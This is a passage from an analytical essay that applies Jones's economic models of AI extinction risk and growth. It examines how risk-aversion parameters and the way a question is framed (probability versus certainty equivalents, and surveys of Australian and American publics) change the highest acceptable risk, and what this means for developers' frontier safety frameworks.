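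In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction. Society should keep using the AI while the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. Under log utility, society should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With a 2% risk, the ratio is 5, which is below the current value of 6, so society should stop immediately. Jones made up both risks for illustration, but they show how an expert who says 2% instead of 1% could reverse the decision.

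The other model has a single risk, δ, that AI kills everyone as soon as society adopts it. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Adoption is worthwhile when

(1 − δ) · U(with AI) > U(without AI)

so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

With initial consumption and population both set to 1, total utility is

U = ū/d + 1/(1 − γ) · 1/(d + (γ − 1) · g)

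where g is the growth rate and d is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, after allowing for births and deaths. Jones's main case has d = 2%. If γ = 2, then ū = 7, and U is 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it. The cut-off is therefore 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise U only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%.

These are Jones's published cut-offs:

| γ | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
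|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This raises the cut-offs sharply because extra years of life, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. But Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, which could justify lower cut-offs.

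With 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the cut-off falls from about 10% to 5% as γ rises from 1.5 to 2. In that range, the two AI Impacts medians can lead to opposite decisions, although they clearly led to the same decision in the $1 billion example. Such values of γ are ordinary in economics. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another analysis of AI growth and extinction, uses values from 0.7 to 2.

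### From small gambles to extinction

If γ is taken from experiments on risk preferences, the cut-off in Jones's formula depends on the elicitation method. Holzmeister and Stefan's average estimates of r range from 0.162, using certainty equivalents, to 0.613, using a choice among six lotteries. These correspond to γ values of 0.838 and 0.387. The certainty equivalents give a cut-off of about 78%. With the lottery choices, the benefits of growth become infinite, and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds a similar result for infinite consumption unappealing, and notes that economists generally focus on values of γ above 1, higher than either estimate here.

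A more basic difficulty is that γ depends on what consumption the curve covers. The invented person who valued a 50% chance of $1,000 at $350 has a γ of about 0.34 if only the prizes count. But Jones's curve applies to everything a person consumes. If the analyst adds $40,000 of annual consumption to each outcome, the same $350 implies a γ of about 52, and the cut-off becomes 1 in 20,000. One answer about a modest bet can therefore justify accepting almost any risk of extinction or almost none, so the curvature measured on small gambles can't sensibly be applied to extinction.

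Small gambles also don't measure how much better life is than death. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption instead of six, the cut-off for γ = 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%. If it were worth three, the cut-off would rise to 8.7%. Analysts estimate the value of life from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid small risks of death, so the choice of method can affect that value too.

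Even a good estimate of γ for large changes in income might not apply to extinction risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that this approach uses people's willingness to shift consumption over time to represent humanity's willingness to risk extinction, which it calls "uncharted territory".

An analyst might nevertheless use a γ of 1.5. If another method raised it by 0.45, the difference between Holzmeister and Stefan's two averages, the cut-off would fall from about 10% to 5%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the same gap would appear at that scale.

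### Asking how much AI risk is acceptable

An analyst could avoid extrapolating from small gambles by asking people directly about AI. In lecture slides on the same model, Jones (2025) asks, "What risk are you willing to take: 1%? 10%?" This question has the form of a probability equivalent. The world without advanced AI is the sure outcome, the gamble leads to either the benefits of AI or extinction, and the answer is a probability.

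A certainty-equivalent question fixes the gamble, for example a 1% chance of extinction and otherwise 10% growth, and asks what guaranteed improvement would be just as good. "What benefit would you need to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe?" is instead a value-equivalent question, because it asks how large the gamble's prize must be. Both questions ask for an outcome, but in the health experiment, value equivalents made people look more cautious than probability equivalents did, while certainty equivalents made them look less cautious. An analyst who expected every question about outcomes to make people look less cautious could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

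Any such gap for AI risk is an inference from experiments on money and health, and the explanations for those experiments make different predictions here:

- Loss aversion alone would make probability equivalents more cautious. With λ = 2.25, someone who would otherwise accept a 4.9% risk would name about 2.2%.
- Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting almost eliminates the gap when the chance of catastrophe is 1%. In a certainty-equivalent question, a 99% chance of the good outcome gets a weight of only 0.91, so people look cautious there too.
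- Difficulty in comparing the options would pull probability answers towards the middle of the scale, making people seem to accept more risk.

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), included trade-offs of both broad types. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. This trade-off resembles a probability equivalent because it fixes the benefits and tests how much risk people will take. Respondents also considered delaying advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Most (80%) supported a 10-year delay, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Like a certainty equivalent, this trade-off fixes the probabilities and varies the outcome, although respondents judged set delays rather than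 naming the longest one they would accept.

The trade-offs involve different benefits, so comparing the raw percentages can't show whether the question affected the answers. Jones's model puts the trade-offs on a rough common scale. With γ = 2 and 2% growth during the wait, a planner would choose either delay over immediate adoption at a 5% risk, but with log utility (γ = 1), the planner wouldn't wait even 10 years. Support for the delays therefore fits a γ of about 2 quite well.

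The refusal to accept a 1% risk doesn't fit any γ of 1 or more. In the model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 years is worth a risk of 8% to 10%, even without the climate benefit. With γ = 2, the loss aversion and probability weighting in Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory would reduce a tolerance of 8.6% to a stated limit of just under 1%.

That match is weak evidence at best, because people may have doubted the promised benefits, refused to gamble with other people's lives, or considered a catastrophe worse than the sum of individual deaths. Asking the same people for a certainty equivalent of the same gamble would help to show how much of their caution comes from the way the question was asked.

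Noetel reports that 94% of respondents to the Australian survey also expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents expected aviation-level safety but did not reject the 1% risk. They could hold both views consistently, because the 1% risk was part of a one-time gamble that might solve climate change. Their expectation of aviation-level safety therefore doesn't tell us the most risk they would accept for such a benefit.

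Other surveys describe the choice in words. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans think developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. Someone who considers a 1% risk safe and someone who insists on one in a million could choose the same answer. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested whether the views of 1,007 likely voters stayed the same when the wording changed. It found majority support for measures to make AI deployment safe, rather than for a ban or no regulation. This finding is useful evidence about policy preferences but doesn't give an analyst a number to compare with a forecast.

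### Two probabilities and two degrees of risk aversion

The table applies Jones's cut-offs for 10% growth and an unchanged death rate to the public's two median answers.

| Stated probability of extinction | γ = 1.01, cut-off 35.0% | γ = 3, cut-off 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Go ahead | Stop |
| 1 in 15 million | Go ahead | Go ahead |

The public's answers are for extinction from any cause. Its answers for AI alone, 2% and 1 in 30 million, lead to the same four decisions, though 2% is only just above the stricter cut-off.

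Switching from percentages to "1 in X" changes the decision only if the planner is risk-averse enough. With a γ close to 1, the decision is the same in either format. A more accurate measurement of γ matters only if the planner believes the higher probability that experts give in percentages. If the planner believes the probability is 1 in 15 million, the measurement doesn't change the decision, since even a planner with a γ of 52 would accept a risk of 1 in 20,000.

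With γ = 2, the working paper's cut-off is 4.9%, so the 5% answer exceeds it by about a tenth of a percentage point. That gap is no firm reason to stop when the answer is a round number. In his slides, however, Jones summarises the cut-offs for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which would make the 5% answer look clearly unacceptable.

Assumptions about the benefits can matter more than either measurement. If AI also halves the death rate, the planner should go ahead in all four cells. For infinite consumption and γ = 3, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the cut-off from 2.6% to 0.9% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 26.9% to 91.0% if AI halves the death rate.

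An AI developer needs a stated limit on risk before it can base a decision on these probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends expressing risk tolerance as a given chance of a given amount of harm, such as deaths or economic damage. It gave one developer's framework 0% on several of its criteria for risk tolerance because it found neither a stated tolerance nor any evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about one. A developer consulting the public could randomly assign people to name either the probability of harm they would accept or the guaranteed improvement they would consider as good as taking the risk. If one group's answers imply a limit above the forecast risk and the other's imply a limit below it, the developer can't claim that the public has accepted that risk.
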